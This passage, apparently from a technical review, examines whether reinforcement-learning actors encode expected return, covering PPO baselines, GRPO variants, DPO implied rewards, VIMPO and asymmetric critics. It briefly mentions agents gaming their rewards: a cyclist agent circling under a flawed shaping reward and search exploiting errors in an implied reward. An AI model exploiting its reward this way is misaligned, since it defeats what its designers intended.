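The average update is the same in every row, but the individual updates are very different. With a baseline of 1,000, most samples push the actor in the wrong direction, and a few large updates in the right direction offset them. A baseline of 2 removes the noise completely, so the state's correct value isn't the baseline with the least noisy updates here.

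Accurate advantages reveal little about the level of return, as a related result in Schulman, Moritz and colleagues shows. If we pick any function $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, all the advantages stay the same. If $\Phi$ is the value function, every state in the altered task has a value of zero. The robot's rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for example, become 0, 0 and 0, and any worse action gets a negative reward on average. Accurate advantages would train an actor identically on both tasks, although the expected return in the altered task is always zero.

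### The discount mismatch

PPO computes its advantages from discounted values, but its users usually measure performance by adding up rewards without a discount. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that the actor's update usually doesn't match the discounted return either. To maximize that return from the start of a run, the update at step $t$ should have a weight of $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, step 500 would count for less than 1% as much as the first step. PPO programs usually leave this weight out, so all steps count equally. Zhang and colleagues say that what the resulting update optimizes is an open problem.

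The inconsistency seems to help. They trained PPO on simulated robot tasks with five discount factors from 0.95 to 1, and a factor below 1 always worked best, even though they scored the agents on undiscounted reward. Discounting makes the critic's targets less noisy, but that doesn't fully explain the benefit. When they gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, performance with no discount dropped significantly on four of six tasks, which suggests that an undiscounted critic generalizes poorly to states it hasn't trained on. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a study of more than 250,000 trained agents, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) also found that performance depended heavily on the discount factor.

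Anyone who looks for return inside a PPO actor therefore has to choose a discount factor. On the robot's path to its reward of 10, the discounted return rises at each step, while the undiscounted return stays at 10, so probing could detect one but not the other. The problem mostly disappears for language models, because their training commonly uses a discount factor of 1, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

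### Advantage normalization

Most PPO programs normalize the advantages before they update the actor, as Suau (2025) notes in *Breaking Habits*. They subtract the average advantage in the batch and divide by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages a typical size of 1.

Suppose a batch has two samples from state X, with returns of 10 and 12, and two from state Y, with returns of 110 and 112. A critic with the correct values, 11 and 111, gives advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, which normalization leaves unchanged. If we multiply all rewards by five and the critic learns the new values, the advantages become ±5, and normalization divides them by their standard deviation, 5, to give ±1 again. The actor's update therefore doesn't reflect the size of the rewards, or the fact that Y's value is about ten times X's.

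At the start of training, the critic may output roughly zero for every state. The advantages are then just the returns, which average 61 with a standard deviation of about 50.

| Sample | Return | Normalized advantage, correct critic | Normalized advantage, untrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, worse action | 10 | −1 | −1.02 |
| X, better action | 12 | +1 | −0.98 |
| Y, worse action | 110 | −1 | +0.98 |
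| Y, better action | 112 | +1 | +1.02 |

With the untrained critic, each update depends mostly on the absolute return. Sampling either action in X makes it less likely, while sampling either action in Y makes it more likely. If the agent samples the two actions equally often, the part common to both actions cancels within each state, leaving a small push towards the better action. That push is 50 times weaker than with the correct critic, because normalization divided it by the spread between the two states.

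The level of return therefore adds noise to an actor's weight updates. The direction of this noise depends on which action the agent sampled, so it doesn't consistently push the hidden layers towards encoding return. The noise shrinks as the critic learns the difference between X and Y.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages made little difference to performance on five simulated robot tasks, but rescaling the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks and significantly reduced performance on another. They suspect that the scale of the targets affects how fast the critic learns. That would explain why the size of returns can matter for training even though advantage normalization removes it from the actor's updates.

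Suau found a larger effect by testing agents in situations they didn't normally reach. In one of his small grid worlds, the agent starts near the left end of a corridor, collects a key there and opens a door at the right end. It observes its position and whether it has the key. A trained agent nearly always has the key when it reaches the door, so it can learn to move right at the door without checking for the key. If it then starts next to the door without the key, it fails.

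Suau trained some PPO agents on advantages and others on action values with no baseline. Both did well from the usual starting point, but only the agents trained on advantages did well from the unusual one. Their action probabilities also changed more when he changed the key observation, so they relied on the key more. The expected gradient is the same for both, so the difference must come from the finite samples. Without a baseline, moving right with the key is reinforced by 1 every time, while moving right without it gets 0, so the mistake isn't corrected. If the baseline depends only on position and the policy picks the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are about 0.006 with the key and −0.99 without it. The actor therefore hardly changes in the common case but changes a lot after the rare mistake.

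Normalizing the advantages removed this benefit, probably because the advantages are all tiny in a batch without rare mistakes, and normalization scales them up to full size. This is consistent with the robot results, because Andrychowicz and colleagues scored agents on the same tasks the agents had trained on. Normalization could change which observations the actor relies on without changing those scores. However, Suau's three grid worlds were built to expose this kind of failure, and he draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

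### How a baseline can change the course of learning

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that a baseline can also determine which policy the actor ends up with. They used a problem with one state and three actions, which earn 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above the baseline that minimizes noise and one 0.5 below it. Both give the same expected gradient and the same amount of noise. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action. With the lower one, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the action that earns 0.7.

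A low baseline makes most results look better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried and rarely samples the alternatives. A high baseline makes most results look worse than expected, which keeps the agent trying other actions. Chung and colleagues proved that in some problems the baseline that makes updates least noisy can leave the agent stuck on the wrong action forever, while a noisier one is certain to lead it to the best action.

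Chung and colleagues saw the same pattern in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was the furthest away. With a baseline that was too low by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which makes much larger updates for unlikely actions than the ordinary gradient does. For the two-action version of the problem, they proved that the ordinary gradient eventually finds the best action, though it can stay near the wrong one for a long time. PPO's clipping also limits updates, so the effect is probably weaker in PPO.

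A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the state's value. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing the noise, which remains unbounded with or without it.

If a PPO critic underestimates return early in training, the actor could commit too soon to the actions it happened to sample. The actor's choices also determine which data it trains on next, so the level of the critic's estimates can affect which policy the actor learns. But this effect comes from chance in early sampling, and the updates still contain no target that would teach the actor to estimate return.

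### GRPO: a group average instead of a critic

When the actor is a language model, the critic is typically another model of similar size, which needs a lot of memory and computing power. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which keeps PPO's clipped objective, but its baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt instead of a critic's estimate. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a critic now dominate reinforcement learning for language models.

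Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage, where $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a group has eight responses, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0.

| Right answers | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
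|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Expected return is highest for a prompt the model always answers correctly and lowest for one it always gets wrong. Neither prompt gives any signal, so GRPO's reward term cannot teach the model to distinguish them.

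In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues criticized the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts whose answers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which have small standard deviations. The division changes the advantage of a single wrong answer in a group of eight from −0.875 to −2.65, but that of a wrong answer in an evenly split group only from −0.5 to −1. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division and also corrects a length bias in GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this bias dilutes the penalty for a wrong answer when the answer is longer, and recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate, or when the easiest prompts seem to dominate training.

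The division does make the size of the actor's updates depend on expected return. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 both when $p = 0.1$ and when $p = 0.9$. The adjustment therefore reflects how uncertain the outcome is, but not whether the model usually succeeds or fails.

It isn't clear that removing the division improves results. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the AI company Mistral, compared normalizing within each group, within each minibatch, and not at all. The three performed about equally well, and responses grew longer at similar rates. Mistral chose to normalize within minibatches because of the criticism of group normalization.

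Recent papers still vary in how they handle the group's standard deviation. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, divides by it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also divides by it, but uses a variant called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the three methods differ in how they treat the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

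Discarding groups distorts the baseline. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight answers contain no right answer. After those groups are discarded, the average success rate in the rest is about 18%, so a right answer looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

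With right-or-wrong rewards, though, these choices affect only how much weight each prompt gets. If we ignore clipping and response length, the expected update for a prompt always points from the features of the model's wrong answers towards those of its right ones. Discarding uniform groups doesn't change that direction, because their advantages are all zero.

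## How much of the return can be recovered from a policy's action probabilities?

A trained actor's action probabilities are sometimes enough to calculate the differences in $Q$ between all the actions in a state, without the critic, a record of rewards or access to the actor's inner layers. Training must have reached the optimum of an objective with a bonus for randomness, and the size of that bonus must be known. Even then, the value of the state can't be calculated. Language models are a partial exception because, under certain conditions, their probabilities determine how much each token raises or lowers the expected reward, leaving only the value of the prompt unknown.

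### The log-probability identity

When a soft actor-critic policy with temperature $\alpha$ matches its target, $V(s) = \alpha \log Z(s)$, and therefore

$$\alpha \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With a finite set of actions, the normalizer $Z(s)$ is the sum of $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ over the actions.

Here are two states with three actions each, with $\alpha = 1$:

| Action | $Q$ in the first state | $Q$ in the second state | Probability in both | Log-probability in both |
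|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 110 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
| B | 9 | 109 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| C | 7 | 107 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

Subtracting the log-probabilities shows that A is better than B by 1 and than C by 3. The two states have values of 10.35 and 110.35 but identical action probabilities, so the probabilities can't be used to tell the states apart.

The log-probabilities are negative even for the best action, because $V$ includes the bonus for the randomness of the current choice. We can get ordinary advantages by adding the entropy of the three probabilities, which measures their randomness and is 0.71 here. This gives +0.36, −0.64 and −2.64, which average zero under the policy. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016) derived this relation for policy gradient methods with an entropy bonus in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*. They had to add a separate estimate of $V$ to turn the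 advantages into action values.

An observer can learn much less from a deterministic actor such as DDPG's, which outputs A whether the action values are 10, 9 and 7 or 10, −50 and −1,000. Low temperatures have a similar effect in practice. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and action values of 10, 9 and 7, the probability of B falls to about 0.00005 and that of C to about $10^{-13}$. The gaps between the values could still be calculated from the exact probabilities, but someone who only watched the agent act would hardly ever see it choose B or C.

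### Any set of values fits some reward

The missing values are a known obstacle in inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain the obstacle by counting unknowns in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 100 states and 3 actions, a reward function has 300 numbers. The policy gives only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 100 unknowns, one per state, can be taken as the state values.

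Cao and colleagues proved that the choice of values is completely free. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v(s)$, there is exactly one reward function that makes the policy optimal and $v$ its correct value function:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Suppose a robot in a corridor drives forward to its charging dock 80% of the time and stops 20% of the time. Stopping ends the run, and so does charging, which is the only action at the dock. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, all of these rewards make that policy optimal:

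| Value of corridor | Value of dock | Reward for driving forward | Reward for stopping | Reward for charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 40.78 | 48.39 | 10 |
| −20 | 30 | −47.22 | −21.61 | 30 |

The robot behaves the same way in the second and third rows, although it is doing very well in the second and choosing between two heavy losses in the third.

The rows differ by *potential-based shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and, as the discussion of PPO showed, leaves all advantages unchanged. Over a whole run, every later state's $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the actions can't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this shaping preserves the optimal policy. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive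 number, it is the only change guaranteed to do so when we know nothing more about the environment.

Other additions to the reward can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) retells the case of a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A potential-based reward would have subtracted on one half of each circle what it added on the other.

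Watching the agent learn wouldn't reveal the return either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts from $Q$ estimates shifted by $\Phi$. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies they behave indistinguishably.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what an observer can infer from objects such as $Q$ functions and policies. An observer who has an exact $Q$ function can calculate the average reward for every action in every state. One who has the corresponding softmax policy and its temperature can do so only up to potential-based shaping. The level of value in each state is therefore the only information that a perfect critic's output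 contains and a perfect actor's lacks. A deterministic optimal policy shows only which actions are best. These results cover finite sets of states and actions, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the one for softmax policies to general state and action spaces, including the continuous ones common in robotics.

Comparing two actors can supply some of the missing information. If we retrained the robot on each of the three rewards with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, its probability of driving forward would stay at 80% with the first reward, fall to 7% with the second and fall almost to zero with the third. The log odds of driving forward change by 0.4 times the dock's value, so an observer with both policies could calculate that value. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different discount factors or environments are generally enough to determine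 the reward up to a constant. But this requires a second actor trained on the same reward, because neither actor's probabilities contain the information alone.

### Why text generation is different

Language models often meet three conditions that the robot doesn't, as Yang and colleagues explain in their survey. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so transitions are deterministic. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, and the discount factor is usually 1.

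Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from a *reference model*, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at the optimum of this objective

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

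Here $V$ is the expected reward minus the expected penalties on later tokens. For every token before the last, $r$ is zero, so $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the change in value that the token causes. For the last token, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the final reward minus the value just before that token.

Take a response of three tokens with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Token | Log-ratio | Change in value | Value afterwards, if the prompt's value is 0.5 | Value afterwards, if the prompt's value is 0.2 |
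|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last row gives the final reward. The log-ratios determine every change in value, so only the starting value is missing.

This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result because here the observer also knows that the reward is zero on every token before the last. Shaping would normally add reward to those tokens, so the only $\Phi$ still possible is one that is the same at every point in every response to a prompt, which shifts all the final rewards for that prompt by the same amount. Someone who can score a single response, using information from outside the policy, can then work out the starting value as well. If the response above earned 1, the prompt's value was 1 minus the total change of 0.5, or 0.5.

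The calculation becomes less reliable if the model uses tools or talks to a person during an episode. A search result can raise or lower the chance of success, but the model didn't generate its text, so the change doesn't appear in any log-ratio.

### From DPO to token-level values

The link between log-ratios and reward became well known through direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training language models on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. At the optimum, its reward is

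$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the value of the prompt. Computing it exactly requires summing over every possible response. DPO avoids this because the standard model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, and the prompt's value cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. If $\beta = 0.5$ and two responses have log-ratios of 1 and −1, their rewards differ by 1, and the preference model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The prediction is the same whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. DPO can therefore train a policy that ranks responses well without any information about which prompts tend to get good responses.

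*From r to Q* extends this to individual tokens. DPO's loss contains only the sum of the log-ratios over a response, so it isn't obvious that each token would get the right share of that sum. The shares might be wrong when data is limited, but they would be right if the data covered every possible response, because the probabilities of all responses together determine the probability of each next token.

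Rafailov and colleagues looked at this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, a user had asked for a salary between 38,000 and 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers edited a correct summary to say the offer was 250,000 for a management position. The implied reward was low on the tokens with these errors and changed little elsewhere, as the identity predicts, but this evidence comes from a few hand-picked examples.

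If log-probabilities contain changes in value, as the identity implies, then searching for a response with a high total log-probability should also find one with high value. A second experiment tested this. Keeping the five most probable partial responses at each step, instead of one, raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-approved ones by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted this as the search exploiting errors in the implied reward. If so, the log-ratios only roughly matched the true changes in value, and the match was worst for the responses that the search ranked highest.

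### VIMPO: training the implied values directly

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned the identity into a training method called value-implicit policy optimization. Unlike GRPO, the method calculates a separate advantage for each token, and it does so from the log-ratios instead of a critic.

Its values are ordinary expected rewards that leave out the penalties on later tokens, which adds a correction to the identity. The advantage of a token is

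$$\hat{A}_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} - \beta\, \text{KL}_t$$

where $\text{KL}_t$ is the average log-ratio over all the tokens that the policy might have chosen at that point. Subtracting it makes the advantages average zero, as they should.

For each prompt, the program samples eight responses and scores them. The group's average reward $\bar{R}$ serves as the missing starting value. Adding up the advantages along a response then gives an implied value at every token, and at the end this total should match the reward $R$ that the response earned. VIMPO trains the policy to reduce the mismatch:

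$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t - (R - \bar{R})\right]^2$$

If half the responses in a group are right, the advantages in a right response should add up to +0.5 and those in a wrong one to −0.5. If we ignore the correction, the changes in the three-token response above add up to 0.5, exactly the target for a right response. No gradient passes through the $\text{KL}_t$ term, because the policy could otherwise reduce the loss by changing that term instead of matching the rewards. A second loss uses the token advantages in PPO's clipped objective. Rewards affect this second loss only through the policy trained by the first loss.

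Kang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 21.1% to 39.5% with VIMPO and to 37.4% with GRPO. VIMPO's largest lead over GRPO was on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, with 20.8% accuracy against GRPO's 17.6%. In another test, they flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, so that some wrong answers counted as right and vice versa. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. They ran each method once, so some of these differences could be chance, and they didn't compare VIMPO with a well-tuned PPO.

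Better accuracy doesn't show that the implied values are correct, since a rough signal could also improve accuracy. Kang and colleagues made a more direct check on one problem, about counting the different toy faces that a set of parts can make. The model gave the right answer, 64, in one response and 216 in another, after wrongly counting "both sets" as an extra choice for some parts. At ten points in each response, they sampled 32 continuations and measured how often these ended in the right answer. In the wrong response, the success rate fell after the counting mistake, and VIMPO's advantages were also unfavourable there. The two signals broadly agreed, but this is a single problem. Kang and colleagues also rescaled both curves to the same range, so the comparison can't show whether the implied changes were the right size.

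A trained model's implied values may change much less than the true ones. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.0005$, so for the advantages in a correct response to add up to 0.5, the log-ratios would have to exceed their averages by a total of 1,000 over at most 4,096 tokens. A trained model may fall far short of that. The PPO update could still work, because the program first normalizes the advantages, which removes their scale.

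VIMPO comes closer than GRPO to training a policy on return, because its loss has a numerical target for the outcome of each response. But that target is the reward minus the group average, so a policy could match it perfectly on an easy prompt and a hard one without its outputs showing which prompt was easier.

### From advantages in the outputs to return in the actor

These identities do not imply that a trained actor represents return. Rafailov and colleagues write in *From r to Q* that a language model is always the optimal soft $Q$ function for some reward. This is true even of a model with random weights, because we can always construct a reward that makes its probabilities optimal. We can use the identity to learn about the reward used in training only if the policy is close to the optimum for that reward.

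In the earlier charging-dock example, the action values were 10 and 0, and the policy drove forward 80% of the time. An observer who assumed this policy was optimal with $\alpha = 1$ would calculate a gap of 1.39 instead of 10. Only a temperature of $\alpha \approx 7.2$ would give the correct gap. For a policy partway through training, no single temperature gives the correct gap in every state. At the start of training, the action probabilities are often nearly equal, which makes the implied gaps close to zero in every state.

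Neural networks may not satisfy the identity even when training has converged. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved it for policies that store a separate number for each action in each state. They say it is unlikely to hold exactly for a network, because changing the weights to correct one state also affects others. It can hold approximately, and their algorithm uses the approximation to estimate $Q$ from the policy, then improves the estimate with Q-learning. The algorithm outperformed both a standard actor-critic method and Q-learning across the full set of Atari games.

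Some training methods have no such optimum. Kang and colleagues ran GRPO without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a choice they describe as common practice. Without that penalty or an entropy bonus, the objective favours putting all the probability on the best responses. At the charging dock, the log-odds of driving forward would keep growing as training continued, even though the gap in value stayed at 10. A log-ratio from such a model therefore depends on how long it was trained as well as on how good the token is.

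The observer also needs the reference model, because a trained model might give a token a high probability only because it is the obvious next word. If both models give a token a probability of 0.9, the implied change in value is zero. If the trained model gives it 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is 1.1, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the implied value rises by 0.55. The trained model doesn't normally receive the reference model's probabilities as an input, so the implied value is something the observer calculates from both networks. The trained model also doesn't need to keep a running total of log-ratios to choose its next token.

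Different computations can produce the same action probabilities. One actor might calculate action values of 110, 109 and 107 in its last layer, while another produces 0, −1 and −3 from a rule that has nothing to do with return. A softmax would convert both sets of numbers to the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone can neither establish that an actor estimates return internally nor rule it out.

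Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use the identity more cautiously. They search a language model's inner layers for neurons that predict its chance of success, and they cite the identity as a motivation for this search, explicitly not as a proof. Their intuition is that a capable policy may implicitly encode information about value. The identity gives this only limited support, because the state's value is the one term that cancels when we compare actions. The identity also concerns the value under an optimal policy, whereas they look for the expected reward of the current model.

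## Does choosing good actions require an estimate of return?

Many tasks can be done perfectly without an estimate of return. An actor has to identify the best action, which can depend on much less information than the return does. The main exceptions are tasks in which the agent can stop and take a known reward, because the best choice then depends on how high the expected return from continuing is. Even in those tasks, a simpler quantity that correlates with return is often enough.

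### The smallest representation that permits good action

Garcin and colleagues define the minimum an actor must represent to perform as well as its network allows. They divide the network into a representation, which turns observations into internal features, and an output head, which turns features into actions. A representation is optimal if some head can perform as well with its features as the whole network could with any features, and if no representation with fewer distinct internal states makes this possible.

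The accept and reject states of the ideal assembly-line actor meet both conditions. They don't help to predict the future, because the quality of the current part doesn't predict the quality of the next. Values, by contrast, are linked over time. An agent that expects seven more correct decisions now will expect six after the next one. The ideal actor therefore lacks both the value and the information needed to calculate it.

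Garcin and colleagues' warning that value information can lead to overfitting also applies here. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 and the actor trains on two levels (versions of the task), one with 3 parts and one with 10. Values above 3 occur only in the ten-part level, so an actor that encodes value often also encodes which level it is in. It could then learn to reject triangular parts in the ten-part level, which would fail on a new line where triangular parts are fine.

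They split the information $I(Z;V)$ that the features $Z$ contain about the value $V$ into two parts, where $L$ is the level:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + \left[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L|V)\right]$$

The first term is information about value within a given level. The bracket is the level-specific part, and they prove that features with more of it also contain more information about the level. The drop in average return from the training levels to the full range of levels is at most

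$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels and returns lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. With 200 levels and returns between −1 and 1, the drop is at most 0.2 if the features contain 1.4 bits about the level, and there is no drop if they contain none.

This is only an upper limit, so an actor whose features identify the level may still do well on new levels. Some information about the level is also unavoidable. For example, if one line has more defective parts than another, even the reject state is a clue to the line. The argument doesn't apply to value information that holds across levels. Ordinary training also doesn't search for the smallest representation, so an actor may keep information it doesn't need.

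### How small can an actor be?

If an actor had to contain a copy of the critic's value function, it would presumably need a network of similar size. In *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021) tested this first on a simple problem. The agent observes its distance and direction from a goal on a line, moves by any amount it chooses, and receives a reward of minus the remaining distance. The best action equals the observation, so a single neuron can solve the problem.

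A one-neuron actor learned this when its critic had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, but not when the critic also had one neuron. In DDPG, this is because a one-neuron linear critic has the same slope for every action, so it pushes the actor in the same direction whether the action falls short or overshoots. The critic therefore needs a more complicated function than the actor does. The ideal actor also lands on the goal every time, so its return is zero from every state, leaving no variation in return for it to represent.

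Mysore and colleagues then trained DDPG, soft actor-critic, PPO and a variant of DDPG on eight standard control tasks and games. For each combination, they found the smallest matching actor and critic that performed within about 10% of the usual setup, then kept that critic and shrank only the actor. They report that this typically removed 70–97% of the actor's weights, with an average of 77%. On Pong, a PPO actor with 67 weights scored 0.83, against 0.85 for one with 4,867. In three of the 23 combinations they report, however, they found no smaller actor that performed well enough.

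These results fit their hypothesis that the critic does most of the modelling of the environment, but don't show that the small actors contain no estimate of return. To represent return, an actor needs only $V$, which can be much simpler than the $Q$ that most of these critics had to learn. A rough estimate of $V$ might take very few neurons. A larger actor could also learn an estimate that a small actor lacks the capacity for.

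Mastikhina and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on simulated control tasks with actors at 32%, 5% and 1% of the normal size, and found that the smaller actors generally did worse. To test whether these actors had too little capacity to compute good actions, they used one actor to collect data and another to learn from it. A normal-sized actor also did worse when it learned from a small actor's data, while the smallest actor generally improved with data from a normal-sized one, at least on the tasks where small actors had done worst compared with normal-sized ones.

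The critics trained with small actors also gave lower value estimates, and the small actors' choices were less varied. Many small actors improved greatly when training used the average or the higher of the two critics' estimates instead of the lower. On one hopping task, they sometimes outperformed the normal-sized actor trained with the lower estimate. The small actors' size had not changed, so lack of capacity can't have been the main problem on those tasks. The evidence is weaker for agents that learned from images, where better data had little effect.

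### Critics with information the actor lacks

A critic is needed only during training, so designers can give it information that the actor will never have. Suppose a parcel worth 10 is behind one of two closed doors, and the robot can open only one. A critic that sees the parcel assigns 10 to one door and 0 to the other. An actor that sees only the doors can't reproduce either estimate. Its best possible estimate is 5 for each door.

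Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained simulated robots this way with DDPG. The critic received the exact positions and velocities of the robot and the objects, while the actor received only a camera image. This improved performance, and the actors could control a real robot arm without training on real-world data. A single image can't show velocity, so the actor lacked part of the critic's input, but only a small part. Each image showed virtually the whole workspace, as Baisero and Amato (2021) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*.

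Baisero and Amato used tasks with more hidden information. In one, the colour of a beacon indicates which of two exits is good. An agent that has seen the beacon can expect a higher return than one that stands in the same place but hasn't seen it. The state of the environment doesn't include what the agent has seen, so a critic that receives only the state must give both the same estimate. Baisero and Amato showed that such a critic generally gives the actor biased updates, and that adding the agent's history to the critic's input removes the bias. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends this result to critics that receive only some of the hidden state. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the critic can use the actor's memory instead of the full history, even though that memory discards some information.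 This works because return depends on what the agent will do, and the agent acts on what is in its memory.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why it helps to let the critic see the state when the actor can't. When the actor's memory can't distinguish two situations, a critic that relies on the same memory learns inaccurate values, but one that also sees the state avoids this error. The proof covers critics that are linear in fixed features and actors whose memory follows a fixed rule.

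They also show that the ideal update is the best fit, using the actor's features, to the advantages from a critic that sees everything. Averaging those advantages over everything hidden from the actor gives the same best fit. If the robot opens each door half the time, the advantage of the left door is +5 when the parcel is there and −5 when it isn't. These average to zero, so the actor learns no preference. The remaining variation of ±5 is error that no update can remove, which is a drawback of giving the critic more information.

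Lambrechts and colleagues note that many recent successes relied on such critics, including one in the magnetic control of fusion plasma. Good actors therefore don't need to match their critic's estimates, though they could still estimate return from their own observations. If a probe found an estimate of 5 in the robot's actor before it chose a door, that number couldn't be a copy of the critic's 10 or 0.

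### Decisions that depend on expected return

In the steering example, raising a road's value didn't change how to drive on it. When there is an option to stop for a known payoff, raising the value of continuing can change the best choice, because the payoff stays the same.

Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed a task of this kind in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives a logical formula and sets its variables one at a time. It earns 1 if the finished formula is true and 0 if it is false, but it can give up at the first step and earn 0.5. A perfect agent would earn 1 from any formula that can be made true, so it should give up only if no solution exists. Its first action therefore shows whether the expected return from trying is 1 or 0.

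Choosing well would require more detailed information about return if the payoff for stopping varied. Suppose a quiz-playing agent can continue or leave with the prize shown on the screen, which varies from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. If the agent chooses well and, at the same point in the game, would refuse 40 but accept 50, its expected return from continuing lies between 40 and 50. Action probabilities ordinarily reveal only differences in value between actions, but here the value of leaving is known. Training on advantages would also lead the actor to make this comparison. If the prize were always 50, the actor would only need to know whether its expected return from continuing was above or below 50, which it might learn from the question number alone.

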